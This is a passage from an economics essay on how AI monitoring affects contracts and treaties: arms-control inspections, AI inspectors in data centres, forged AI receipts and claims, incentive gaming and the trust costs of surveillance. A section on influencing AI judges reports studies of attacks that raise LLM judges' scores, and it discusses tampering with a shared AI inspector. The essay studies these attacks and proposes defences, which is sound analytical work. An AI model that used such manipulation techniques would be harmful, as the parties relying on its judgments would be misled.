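Here k is the cost of trying to arm for one period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects it. G is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than if the rival caught and punished it. S is the total value of the deal compared with no deal, which is the most the rival could offer as a reward for complying. The left side is that reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

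Suppose d is 0.9, k is 1, λ is 10 percent, G is 100 and S is 20. The rival then has to detect at least 38 percent of attempts. Suppose also that inspections that detect more than half would reveal so much that the rival would rather attack than keep the deal. Inspections that detect between 38 and 50 percent can then support an agreement. If the chance of arming successfully rises to 15 percent, the rival has to detect 64 percent, and no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

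If spies and satellites can detect enough, states can make a deal without inspections. This explains why some weapons are easier to limit than others. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count. They never managed to limit armies and air forces. France insisted on inspections to keep track of Germany, while Britain feared that inspections would expose its own weaknesses. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

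Iraq is a more recent example. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Without those inspections, the United States couldn't be sure the programmes had ended. Iraq had previously hidden much of this work, and outsiders discovered some of what remained only after Saddam's son-in-law defected. Coe and Vaynman argue that this uncertainty contributed to the 2003 invasion.

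These cases cover nearly 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off didn't necessarily cause that much spending. Domestic politics is another possible explanation. Coe and Vaynman reply that politicians can oppose a treaty effectively because its inspections are too weak to reassure people. In a later book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible.

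The original theory does not easily explain the end of New START. The model predicts that states will always make a deal if there is no trade-off. Satellites could detect a large build-up of launchers while revealing much less than inspectors do, yet the United States and Russia let the limits lapse. However, an agreement between two states may be less attractive when a third is expanding its arsenal, a factor that mattered in 2026 but that the model leaves out.

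#### Could an AI inspector keep the secrets?

The trade-off is likely to be severe for AI agreements, because a data centre may hold military plans, companies' designs and private citizens' records alongside the training run that inspectors want to see. An AI system inside the site could replace the human inspector, examining everything but reporting only whether the state had complied. The trusted data centre that Harack and colleagues describe similarly uses methods that keep the underlying records hidden.

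In the model, this would raise the chance of detection without improving the rival's prospects in a war. If the limit in the numerical example rose from 50 to 70 percent, a deal would be possible even when the rival had to detect 64 percent of attempts.

However, both governments would have to trust the same machine. The host would worry that the machine could covertly send secrets to the rival, and the rival would worry that the host had tampered with it or given it false records. They could build it together, but then each would have to make sure that the other hadn't sabotaged a part.

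If the rival could choose its own questions, it could pick out one possibility from more than a million with 20 yes-or-no answers. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone could ask them.

The hardest case is when the monitoring system reports a violation. The rival has to decide whether to abandon the treaty without seeing the evidence, and an innocent host can clear itself only by revealing the information the system was meant to protect. The parties could agree to release the evidence in stages, starting with the records that triggered the finding and sending in human inspectors only if those records didn't settle the matter. A host with something to hide could still refuse at any stage, but its refusal would be evidence of a violation.

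An AI inspector would also have solved only part of the problem in Iraq. It could have replaced human inspectors who might have been spies, but someone would still have had to bring sensors into Saddam's palaces, and Iraq's rival would have learned which buildings mattered by seeing where Iraq objected. Data centres are a better place to start because most of the relevant records are already digital, and data centre owners could agree to the inspector before they install the chips.

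## How can the monitors be gamed?

A government that hosts an AI inspector might feed it false records. Anyone who could lose money or a job because of a monitor's finding has a similar temptation, and there are four main ways to give in to it:

- People can move their effort to whatever the monitor measures. If a camera counts chores, a carer may clean the kitchen twice and leave the elderly man on his own.
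- They can produce the evidence without the conduct, as when she writes up a walk that never took place.
- They can corrupt the record or the model, for instance by deleting footage or by wording notes so that an AI model rates them too highly.
- Whoever runs the monitor can bend it in one side's favour, which economists call *capture*.

Cleaning the kitchen twice breaks no rule, so better fraud detection would do nothing about it.

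### Doing only what the monitor measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a debate about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of whatever was in the test.

The paper shows that the opponents can be right. In its model, a worker on a fixed salary will do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how she divides her attention between tasks, so she divides it as the employer wishes. Once the employer pays extra for a task that can be measured, she moves all her attention to it. If the job is worth nothing without another task that isn't measured, a fixed wage is best, however precisely the employer can measure the first.

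Even a worker who cares how she spends her time will change how she spends it when one of her tasks is measured more completely. Suppose a carer divides an eight-hour day between doing chores and keeping the man she looks after company. The day's value to his family is $10 times the hours of chores times the hours of company, so he needs both. She enjoys the company, so moving one hour from company to chores costs her $3 in lost enjoyment, a second hour $6, a third $9 and a fourth $12. Her agency pays her $10 for each recorded hour of chores. A paper checklist records 40 percent of those hours, and an AI camera records 95 percent.

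| | No bonus | Bonus with checklist | Bonus with camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected bonus for an extra hour of chores | $0 | $4 | $9.50 |
| Hours of chores | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Hours of company | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Value to the family | $160 | $150 | $70 |
| Carer's lost enjoyment | $0 | $3 | $18 |
| Total value | $160 | $147 | $52 |

The camera cuts the total value by almost two thirds, even though it is free here and far more accurate than the checklist. The agency would do better to drop the bonus, but it may not realise this because its records don't show the missing company.

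Suppose AI can measure company too, and the agency pays $10 for each recorded hour of chores or company. If the monitor records 80 percent of the carer's company, she earns only $1.50 more by moving an hour from company to chores, so she stays with four hours of each. If it records only half, she earns $4.50 more and moves one hour. The agency could correct this by paying $19 for each recorded hour of company. The measure of company can therefore be much less accurate than the measure of chores, as long as the agency knows how much company it misses.

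Measuring a second task can also make new promises possible. Holmström and Milgrom note that commercial building contracts commonly reward finishing on time, while home renovation contracts rarely do. They think this is because commercial buyers can specify and check quality, whereas a homeowner who paid for speed might get shoddy work. They acknowledge that homeowners' frequent changes of plan are another plausible reason. If the first explanation is right, cheap AI inspections of wiring and plaster could give homeowners enforceable deadlines.

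However, an AI system would probably measure companionship by something like minutes of conversation, and the carer could raise that number by talking during the man's favourite programme. When an essential part of the work can't be measured well, Holmström and Milgrom suggest dividing the work into separate jobs. The agency could pay a cleaner by the task and pay the carer a fixed salary.

### Producing the evidence without the conduct

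In May 2024, the American bank Wells Fargo fired more than a dozen people in its wealth and investment unit after investigating claims that they had faked work. Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for 'Simulation of Keyboard Activity'* (2024) quotes the bank's regulatory filings on the "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work". In such a case, a keystroke log can be accurate and still mislead an employer who treats typing as evidence of work.

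Generative AI can imitate much richer evidence. *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* (Small, 2026) describes a driver in Austin, Texas, who marked an order as delivered as soon as he accepted it, then sent the customer an AI-generated picture of the food at the front door. The picture looked nothing like the customer's actual door, and DoorDash banned the driver.

Many payments now depend on pictures. Banks accept photographs of cheques, employers accept photographs of receipts, and insurers pay for damage they have seen only in images, as Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) points out.

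The clearest figures on forgery come from AppZen, whose software checks expense claims. In March 2025, none of the fake receipts it caught were made with AI. By that September the share was about 14 percent, according to ICAEW (2025), an accountancy body, and by mid-May 2026 it was 70.8 percent, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud*. The 1,471 AI fakes came from 745 employees at 174 companies and totaled $148,143, or about $100 each. AppZen's co-founder thinks employees keep the amounts small so that companies will approve the claims automatically.

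These figures show a change in how people forge receipts, not necessarily a rise in forgery. Some employees may have switched from templates to AI, and AppZen may have become better at recognising AI fakes. In Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, the co-founder says fakes are still "an extremely small percentage" of all receipts.

Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI to Generate Fake Expense Receipts* (2026) suggests that many more people have tried it. Four in ten American respondents said they had done this, though some had only recreated a receipt they had lost. AppZen's figure is for receipts rather than people, so both could be right. Emburse also sells expense software, which gives it a reason to publicise the problem.

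#### Insurance claims

British insurers detected about 98,400 fraudulent claims worth £1.16 billion in 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Fraud in UK Topped £1B in 2024* (2025). Aviva (2026) found more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million across its brands in 2025, and says fraudsters increasingly use AI to invent accident scenes and damage. Another insurer, Admiral, detected £86.8 million of fraud in 2025, up 71 percent in a year. In one trick Admiral has seen, someone edits a new number plate onto a picture of a damaged car and claims for it twice (Autotrade.ie, *AI being used for fraudulent vehicle insurance claims*).

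None of these totals shows how much of the fraud involved AI, and all of them leave out undetected fraud. Verisk (2026), which sells fraud-detection tools, surveyed 300 American claims professionals. Some 99 percent had seen altered documents, but only 32 percent were very confident that they could spot a deepfake. In a separate survey of 1,000 consumers, 36 percent said they would consider digitally altering a claim, although for some this might mean only brightening a photograph. *AI is making fake claims easy* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that Australian insurers also say their defences have not kept pace.

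Asking for more documents may not help. Five documents used to be stronger evidence than one partly because forging five took five times the work, but a language model can give an invented supplier a long paper trail, according to Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud*. *How to tackle increasing AI fraud in insurance using blockchain* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes a Dutch man whose travel claims came with convincing invoices, hospital discharge summaries and stamped doctors' notes.

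Forgery also makes genuine evidence less useful. In *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026), an insurance claims investigator worries that real footage is being dismissed as AI-generated. An insurer that can't tell real footage from fake may demand an inspection before it pays, and a small claim may not be worth inspecting. In such cases, AI makes a promise harder to enforce.

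### Influencing an AI judge

If an AI model decides whether a report or a hotel meets the terms of a contract, the party being judged can try to influence the model instead of doing better work. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) reports raising AI judges' scores in more than 65 percent of attempts, by one or two points on a nine-point scale, without changing the text's meaning. In the travel contract that required a hotel rating of at least 7 out of 10, a shift of that size could qualify a hotel that deserved a 5 or a 6.

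*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such research, describes tests of 15 kinds of attack on 12 models. The judges were vulnerable across a wide range of tasks, and the strongest attacks succeeded every time against some models. Those were small open models, much weaker than today's best, so the 100 percent rate probably overstates the danger to a well-funded arbitration service. Changing a judge's instructions also shifted its resistance by up to 40 percentage points. Two parties who agree on a model therefore also need to agree on its instructions and test both against attempts to cheat.

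A clause that makes the model's finding binding adds to the risk, because a model can run exactly as agreed and still be manipulated. The parties could ban attempts to influence the model and let a person review the original evidence if either side suspects such an attempt.

They could also use more than one judge. *Turning Bias into Bugs* finds that each model has its own weaknesses and that attacks on one don't readily work on another. If attacks succeeded against each of two judges 65 percent of the time, independently, they would succeed against both 42 percent of the time. Choosing the judge at random after both sides have submitted their evidence would make attacks even harder to prepare.

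### Who runs the monitor?

In an earlier scandal at Wells Fargo, staff opened bogus accounts for customers. When the bank fired people over this, it had to file a notice for any who were registered with the regulator of American brokers. The regulator was therefore relying on the bank to write the records that would expose it. It received more than 600 notices, but only 207 gave details that pointed to the bogus accounts, according to Fortune (2016). A group of senators said the gaps might have kept regulators from stopping the practice sooner.

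Officials can also manipulate a measure. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study of Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for a welfare programme. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget.

A single AI model could replace thousands of inspectors, any of whom might take a bribe or go easy on a friend. This would remove many small opportunities for favouritism, but it would give people much more reason to influence those who choose the model, set its thresholds and store its records.

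An employer who runs the monitor also saves money whenever it gives a bad reading, because no bonus is due. In the earlier example, the worker with no savings had an effort cost of 10 and earned a bonus of 11.1 if the AI signal was "good", which happened 95 percent of the time when she worked. If the employer quietly made the test stricter, so that honest work passed only 85 percent of the time, her expected bonus would fall to 9.4, less than her effort cost. She would find the change hard to notice, because in 20 jobs she would get about three bad readings instead of one.

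The two sides can guard against this by specifying the model version and threshold in the contract and by each keeping a copy of the records. If they hire an outside company to run the monitor, they should pay it the same fee whatever it finds. Even then, a company that depends on employers for its business has a reason to please them.

### Why accuracy falls once money depends on it

A monitor's test results can be misleading because developers usually measure accuracy before anyone has a reason to cheat. Suppose that once the bonus is in place, the same worker can spend 1 on forging the evidence instead of 10 on doing the work, and that a forgery earns a good reading 60 percent of the time. On average, forging leaves her with 5.7 and working with 0.6, so she forges. The monitor's 5 percent error rate for people who did nothing no longer applies, because people who do nothing now send in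 forgeries.

To make honest work worthwhile again, the bonus has to be at least

(10 − 1) / (0.95 − 0.60) ≈ 25.7,

which raises her expected pay from 10.6 to 24.4. If the job is worth 40 to the employer, it survives. If forgeries worked 80 percent of the time, her expected pay would have to be 57 and the job would disappear, even though the monitor still had the same excellent test results.

Zhang (2025), in *Generative AI and Information Asymmetry*, is more optimistic. Zhang's main model assumes that workers can't manipulate AI signals, and in an extension Zhang concludes that simple penalties will prevent manipulation once the signals are precise. Precision does help in one way, because it lets the employer pay a smaller bonus, so workers have less to gain by forging evidence. But a monitor that judges honest evidence very precisely can still be easy to fool. Penalties also work only if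 the employer catches forgeries and the forger has something to lose.

#### An experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Their app guessed traits such as income or intelligence from how people used their phones. The researchers then offered money to anyone the app placed in a particular group. One message promised up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the recipient was a high earner.

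When participants learned how the app made its guesses, standard algorithms became 23 percent less accurate on average. An algorithm that took into account how hard each behaviour was to fake lost only about 8 percent of its accuracy. People could change their outgoing calls and texts more easily than their incoming ones, which depend on somebody else. They also found it easier to change the average length of their calls than how much the length varied.

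The experiment used phone records and fairly simple algorithms, so its percentages don't apply to a language model that grades reports. But anyone who wants to use a monitor in a contract could first test it the same way, by paying some people to try to fool it, and then use the error rate from that test.

#### Putting less weight on the score

If people can manipulate a score, the buyer should rely on it less than the data seem to justify. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, prove this in a model where the score is

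x = η + mβγ.

Here η is a supplier's true quality, γ is its skill at gaming, m is how easily anyone can manipulate the score, and β is the weight the buyer gives the score when estimating quality. If the buyer ignores the score, nobody games it, and a score one point higher means quality one point higher. A naive buyer therefore sets β to 1. Suppliers respond by gaming the score, so it partly measures their skill at gaming. The buyer can subtract the average exaggeration but can't tell which suppliers exaggerated most.

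A buyer who keeps updating the weight to fit the latest data might settle on 0.7. Frankel and Kartik show that the buyer would do better to commit to a lower weight, such as 0.6. Their example fits a simple case in which quality and skill at gaming vary equally and independently, and m² is 7/8:

| Weight on the score | Extra quality indicated by one more point | Remaining error (ignoring the score = 100) |
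|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 88 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 27 |

Once suppliers respond, a weight of 1 is barely better than ignoring the score, even though a trial before adoption would have suggested that it leaves no error.

A buyer who uses a weight of 0.6 will see data that seem to justify 0.76, and will be tempted to raise the weight. A written contract can prevent this. Competing lenders have no such contract with each other, so a lender that deliberately underused credit data would lose business to its rivals.

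### What makes gaming harder?

Employers can leave workers uncertain about what will count. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a worker who has two measured tasks. She knows which one she finds easier, but her employer doesn't. If the employer publishes a simple pay formula, she concentrates too much on the easier task. The employer can instead announce two formulas, each favouring a different task, then pick one at random and tell her which only after she has finished.

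Suppose a coin toss decides whether the carer earns $20 for each hour of chores or $20 for each hour of company, and the other task pays nothing. If she spends all eight hours on chores, she gets either $160 or nothing. If she divides them equally, she gets $80 for certain. Both choices average $80, so a carer who dislikes risk will divide her time, and one who doesn't mind risk will do whatever she finds easier.

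Ederer and colleagues show that a published formula is better than an uncertain one if the worker has no private knowledge about the tasks, if she doesn't dislike risk enough, or if the employer has little need for balance between the tasks. Uncertainty about the formula works best when she only slightly prefers one task and both measures are precise. But a worker who dislikes risk will want higher pay to accept the uncertainty, and uncertainty can't protect a task that nobody measures, since no formula can reward it.

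Keeping the formula completely secret makes the promise harder to enforce. A worker who doesn't know the formula can't prove that her employer misapplied it, and European law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The employer could avoid most of this problem by publishing both formulas and having a third party keep the result of the coin toss secret.

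Random audits can deter forgery even when software can't detect it. If an employer thoroughly investigates 2 percent of small receipts, forging a $100 receipt isn't worth the risk for anyone who would lose more than $4,900 if caught. Most employees would lose more than that if they were fired. The threat means little to someone working under a false identity, as the DoorDash driver may have been. His customer suspected that he had hacked another driver's account.

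That case also showed a limit of controlling how people collect evidence. DoorDash drivers can normally submit only photographs taken inside the company's app, according to The Takeout's *DoorDash AI Delivery Scam Gets One Driver Banned In Texas*. The customer guessed that this driver had bypassed the restriction with a modified phone. Chakraborty proposes storing insurance records on a blockchain, but this would preserve a forged invoice as well as a real one, as would signing the records.

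Evidence is most useful when it comes from a source the suspected cheat doesn't control. An employer can compare a receipt with the card company's record of the payment, and a delivery company can ask the customer whether the food arrived. An elderly man who can't remember whether he went for a walk is a weaker check on his carer's notes. Sensors on the front door and in his shoe would be better, because the easiest way for the carer to set off both is to take him for a walk.

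## When does checking weaken trust or remove useful vagueness?

Suppose the elderly man's family installs free sensors that the carer can't fool. The family could still end up worse off, because good evidence about one part of her job can undermine a promise about another part.

### How a better measure can break a promise

The family wants the carer to be patient. Nobody can prove patience in court, so the family relies on a relational contract and promises her a bonus of 30 at the end of each year in which she is patient. If she has been patient, the family could still keep the 30 by claiming otherwise, but she would know this was a lie and would never believe such a promise again.

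Suppose the arrangement is worth 10 a year to the family after it pays the bonus, and that without the arrangement the family would gain nothing from employing her. At an interest rate of 25 percent, a gain of 10 in every future year is worth 10 / 0.25 = 40 today. If the family cheated, it would save 30 but lose 40, so it pays the bonus.

Now suppose a monitor can count chores well enough to support a formal contract worth 4 a year. The carer would accept this contract even from a family that had cheated her, because a court would enforce it. If the family keeps its informal promise, it now protects only the difference between 10 and 4, which is worth

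(10 − 4) / 0.25 = 24.

That is less than 30, so the family would cheat. The carer expects this, so she stops trying to be patient, and only the chore contract remains. The yearly gain falls from 10 to 4, even though the monitor was free and made no mistakes.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) proved in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* that a good enough formal contract can make every informal one impossible, even one that would otherwise have worked perfectly. In their model, the employer can sometimes sustain a smaller informal bonus. The example rules this out by assuming that the carer wouldn't make the effort for less than 30.

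The harm depends on how good the formal contract is:

| Yearly value of the formal contract alone | Value today of keeping the promise | Does the family keep it? | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | Yes | 10 |
| 2 | 32 | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | 24 | No | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | No | 8 |
| 12 | None | It no longer needs to | 12 |

The monitor does harm if the formal contract is worth between 2.5 and 10 a year, and it does the most harm when it is only just good enough to break the promise. This is a concern with AI because it will probably be able to verify some parts of a job long before the rest.

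A better measure can also keep an informal promise from failing. Suppose the arrangement is worth only 7 a year, and no formal contract would be worth having on its own. The arrangement is then worth 28 today, slightly too little to make the family pay the promised 30. If a crude chore monitor adds 1 a year when used alongside the informal bonus, the value rises to 32 and the family will pay. The monitor helps because it makes the relationship more valuable without giving the family anything to fall back on if the relationship ends.

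Baker and colleagues cite Lincoln Electric, an American welding equipment maker, as a firm that combines both kinds of promise. It pays its workers for each piece they make, which is easy to count. In a typical year, half of a worker's pay came from a bonus based on managers' own judgment of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. So precise measurement and informal promises can coexist, though we can't tell from one very successful firm how often they do.

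The minibus trackers in Nairobi posed less of this danger because they gave owners no new court-enforceable contract to fall back on.

### Formal terms that leave room for trust

Informal promises are weakest near the end of a relationship, when there is little future business to protect. Formal terms could fill that gap, but the wrong ones only move it. Ganglmair, Klix and Shin (2025), in *Hybrid Contracting in Repeated Interactions*, study two firms that cooperate for a fixed number of periods. In each period, each firm can work, loaf or shirk. The following payoffs fit their model:

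- If both firms work, each gets 1.
- If both loaf, each gets 0.5.
- If both shirk, each gets nothing.
- If one shirks while the other works, the shirker gets 1.4.

In the last period, neither firm can credibly promise to work, because shirking would give it a higher payoff and nobody could punish it afterwards. They can both loaf, however, since neither gains by doing anything else while the other loafs. The prospect of loafing together is enough to keep them working until then. A firm that shirked in the second-to-last period would gain 0.4, but the other firm would respond by shirking in the last period, and the cheat would lose the 0.5 from loafing. A firm therefore doesn't gain by cheating as long as it values a payoff in the next period at 80 percent or more of the same payoff today.

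Suppose a monitor can now prove what each firm does in the last period, so the firms can write a contract covering it. The obvious contract requires both to work in that period whatever happened before, but then neither can punish the other for having shirked earlier. The second-to-last period becomes the last one in which they have any choice, so they shirk then instead and gain nothing from the contract.

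A looser contract that forbids only shirking in the last period does better, because the firms can then work in that period if all has gone well and loaf if it hasn't. A firm that shirked earlier would get 0.5 instead of 1 in the last period. That loss is enough to deter it, so both firms work from beginning to end. The firms could also agree to work in the last period unless one of them has already cheated, in which case both would shirk, which in practice might mean cancelling the project. Since a cheat would then lose the full 1, this contract works even for firms that value the next period at only 40 percent of today.

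Ganglmair and colleagues use the model to explain why many business alliances start with loose arrangements and add binding terms later. The result depends on both firms knowing when their cooperation will end. They also cite mixed evidence. In a laboratory experiment, complete contracts tended to replace trust, while in a survey of European firms, trust was associated with flexibility outside the contract.

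Contracts can also support trust through terms that nobody normally enforces. Iossa and Spagnolo, in *Contracts as Threats*, show that it is often best for a contract to require a burdensome, easily verified task that neither side wants. For example, an agency could require its carers to fill in a detailed log every hour. The agency overlooks missing entries as long as a carer is patient, but insists on every entry if she becomes impatient. It can easily prove that she didn't fill in the log, even though it can't prove that she was impatient.

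Such a clause works only if the agency can choose when to enforce it. If software deducted pay for every missing entry, the log would become a daily nuisance and the agency could no longer use the clause as a threat.

### Does checking make people try less?

The people in these models care only about payoffs, but real employees may also resent a monitor. According to the theory of *motivation crowding* in psychology and economics, a reward weakens people's own motivation if it feels controlling and strengthens it if it feels supportive. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (2026), a review of such research, mentions evidence on both sides.

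Payment reduced volunteers' effort in one field study, but it did not undermine the motivation of the programmers who wrote Apache, a free web server.

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld 2006) reports the best-known experiment on control. An agent had 120 points and could give some to a principal, who received double the amount given. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum. When the minimum available was 5 points, agents gave about 12 on average if the principal imposed it and 25 if the principal left them free. With a minimum of 10, they gave 17.5 and 23, and with a minimum of 20, they gave 25 and 27. Most agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. The lowest minimum reduced giving the most, because it offended agents without forcing them to give much.

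Later experiments suggest that the effect is real but often small. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment four times and largely confirmed the effect, but it was usually too small to make control a mistake. *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists their result as mixed. In another version, the players had an informal agreement, and the effect disappeared when the minimum applied to both. A family that records how its carer behaves might therefore cause less offence if it also records how it treats her.

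#### The late parents

Fines can backfire too. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four, and a teacher had to stay whenever a parent was late. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began to charge 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later, they dropped the fine. The average number of late arrivals per centre each week was:

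| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

A common explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but once there was a fine, they began to treat lateness as a service they could buy. At 10 shekels it was cheap, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 an hour. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation based on the contract, which gave the closing time but no penalty for lateness. Parents could only guess what would happen if they were late too often. The centre might, for example, refuse to take their child. When the centre introduced the fine, parents learned that the worst penalty was 10 shekels. They still knew this after the centre dropped the fine, which would explain why they kept arriving late.

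The centres already knew who was late, so the study tests the effect of specifying a penalty, not of better monitoring. A much larger fine would probably have worked. But a centre that used software to record each pickup and bill parents automatically could easily make the same mistake.

*Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, includes doubts that the study took place exactly as described, partly because the number of children at each centre never appears to change. The published table gives only one figure for each centre, which may be its usual enrolment. The economist Ariel Rubinstein had raised similar concerns years earlier. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini responded with a new study of ten centres, whose managers agreed to let Rubinstein phone them. Lateness again rose after the fine began, and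 rose further after the fine ended. It increased most among families who had often been late before the fine.

That follow-up came from the same two economists, and other evidence points the other way. When other researchers described the day-care situation in online surveys, respondents said that a fine would make them less likely to be late, and they returned to their original answers once the fine was removed. People may be poor judges of how they would behave, but Dusek, Pardo and Traxler (2020) observed real behaviour in *Salience, Incentives, and Timely Compliance*. They randomly varied the information sent with 80,000 speeding tickets and found that emphasising the penalties for late payment persistently increased the share of people who paid. Unlike the day-care parents, though, a driver with a speeding ticket already knows that the state will demand money and has no friendly understanding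 with it to spoil.

#### Workers behind a curtain

Monitoring can also stop people from finding better ways to work. In a study published in 2012, Ethan Bernstein sent researchers to work undercover on the production lines of a mobile phone factory in China, where managers could see everything. The workers had invented faster methods but hid them whenever a manager came near, because following the official procedure was less trouble than explaining why they hadn't. Bernstein put curtains around a few of the lines, and their output rose by 10 to 15 percent.

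The curtain stopped managers only from seeing how the workers made the phones. Managers still counted the phones, and the workers could still see each other. An employer who can measure results well may therefore do better not to film how people achieve them. This applies less to care work, where much of the result is how the carer behaves.

The effect of monitoring also depends on who is monitored. In an experiment with trucking firms in Liberia, Golvine de Rochambeau found that GPS trackers improved drivers' performance on average but made drivers who were already motivated perform worse. A firm that knew which drivers were motivated could track only the others, but those drivers would then learn that the firm considered them unmotivated.

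### When a contract should leave things out

Contracts are often vague because precise terms are expensive to write, but some vagueness would be worth keeping even if drafting were free. *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1998) shows that when some conduct can't be verified, it is often best to leave other conduct unspecified, even if a court could verify it.

Suppose a supplier can make good parts for 6 each or poor ones for 5, and the price is 10. The buyer can tell the difference from the first few parts but can't prove it in court. She can use 100 good parts but only 40 poor ones. A court can easily verify how many parts she orders, so the contract could fix the number at 100. But the supplier would then earn 400 from good parts and 500 from poor ones, so it would make poor ones.

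If the contract instead lets the buyer choose how many parts to order after seeing the first few, she will order 100 if they are good and 40 if they aren't. The supplier would earn 400 from good parts and only 200 from poor ones, so it makes good ones. The buyer rewards quality that she couldn't have put in a contract just by buying what she can use, even if she isn't fair-minded and doesn't think about future orders.

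Leaving the quantity out of the contract helps because the buyer can respond to the quality they receive by adjusting how much they buy. If an AI monitor could verify quality, the contract could specify both, and the gap would be unnecessary. But a monitor that only made deliveries easier to count might lead the parties to fix the quantity, and quality would suffer.

#### When it is better not to know

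Information can also weaken a threat. The economist Jacques Crémer showed in 1995 that an employer may be better off knowing less about why a worker failed, because understanding the reasons makes it harder to fire the worker.

Suppose half of all shop managers are able and will be worth 60 to the owner next year. The other half will be worth 40, so a replacement is worth 50 on average. The chances of a bad year are as follows:

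| Manager | Chance of a bad year |
|---|---|
| Able and hard-working | 20% |
| Able but lazy | 60% |
| Less able | 80% |

Suppose the owner can't tell which managers are able but expects able ones to work hard. After a bad year, there is only a 20 percent chance that the manager is able. Keeping her is then worth 44 on average, less than a replacement, so the owner fires her. An able manager knows this and works hard to avoid a bad year.

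Suppose an AI system analyses everything the manager has done and shows that she is able. The owner will keep her even after a bad year, because 60 is more than 50. The manager can predict this, so she has no reason to work hard. Even a recording of her idling wouldn't help the owner, who would still do better by keeping her.

An owner who can't tell good managers from poor ones also makes mistakes, firing some good ones who were unlucky and keeping some poor ones who had a good year. If the monitor could prove effort, the contract could reward it directly instead of relying on the threat of dismissal. The problem arises when AI can explain a failure but the contract can't depend on the explanation.

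Information that arrives too early can also make insurance impossible, as Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971. Suppose each of 100 people has a 1 percent chance of needing care that costs $100,000. They can each pay $1,000 into a common fund, which on average covers the cost. If an AI model could predict who would need care before they paid, those who wouldn't need it would refuse to join, and anyone who would need it would face the full $100,000 bill. The total cost of care would be the same, but people would lose the chance to share a risk that they all would have wanted to share before the prediction.

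They can avoid this by signing before anyone sees the prediction, or by agreeing not to base the price on it. A prediction can still be valuable if it helps someone prevent the illness. Hirshleifer's argument applies to bad luck, where an insurer can spread the losses but not prevent them. The case for tracking drivers is stronger, because some drive more safely when a discount depends on it.

#### When vagueness causes resentment

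In Hart and Moore's 2008 theory, vague terms cause a problem that better evidence could reduce. They treat a contract as a *reference point*, meaning each side judges the outcome against the best result the contract allowed it. If a contract leaves the price open, the buyer feels entitled to the lowest price in the range and the seller to the highest. They can't both get what they expect, and whoever is disappointed does a slightly worse job in ways that nobody can prove.

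Suppose a contract allows any price from 40 to 60. If the buyer hopes for 40 and the seller for 60, their disappointments add up to 20 wherever the price ends up. If each unit of disappointment leads to poor work that costs half a unit, they lose 10 between them. A fixed price of 50 would avoid this loss, but the deal would fall through whenever the seller's costs rose above 50 or the goods became worth less than 50 to the buyer. The parties do better with a price range if such changes are common, and with a fixed price if they are rare.

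In an experiment published in 2011, Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder found that sellers deliberately did worse work much more often under flexible contracts than under rigid ones. If AI could verify the seller's costs, the contract could set a price for each level of cost, and the parties would have nothing to argue over. But they would have to trust the AI's figures, or they would argue about those instead.

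This is still consistent with letting the buyer choose how many parts to order, because that choice rewards the supplier for quality, whereas an argument over price only divides the gains. A contract should leave a decision open if that lets one side respond to conduct it can see but can't prove.

### Agreements that depend on ambiguity

Vague terms can keep disputes out of court. The legal scholar Claire Hill argues that the cost and uncertainty of a lawsuit over a complex contract act like a bond posted by both sides, discouraging each from suing before trying to settle. *Rational Contract Design* (Thomas 2023) describes this as a rare challenge to the view that drafting and enforcement costs explain vague terms. If an AI arbitrator could answer every question cheaply and predictably, firms might bring claims that they now settle informally. But the cost of a lawsuit also protects a large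 firm that cheats a small one, because the small firm can't afford to sue.

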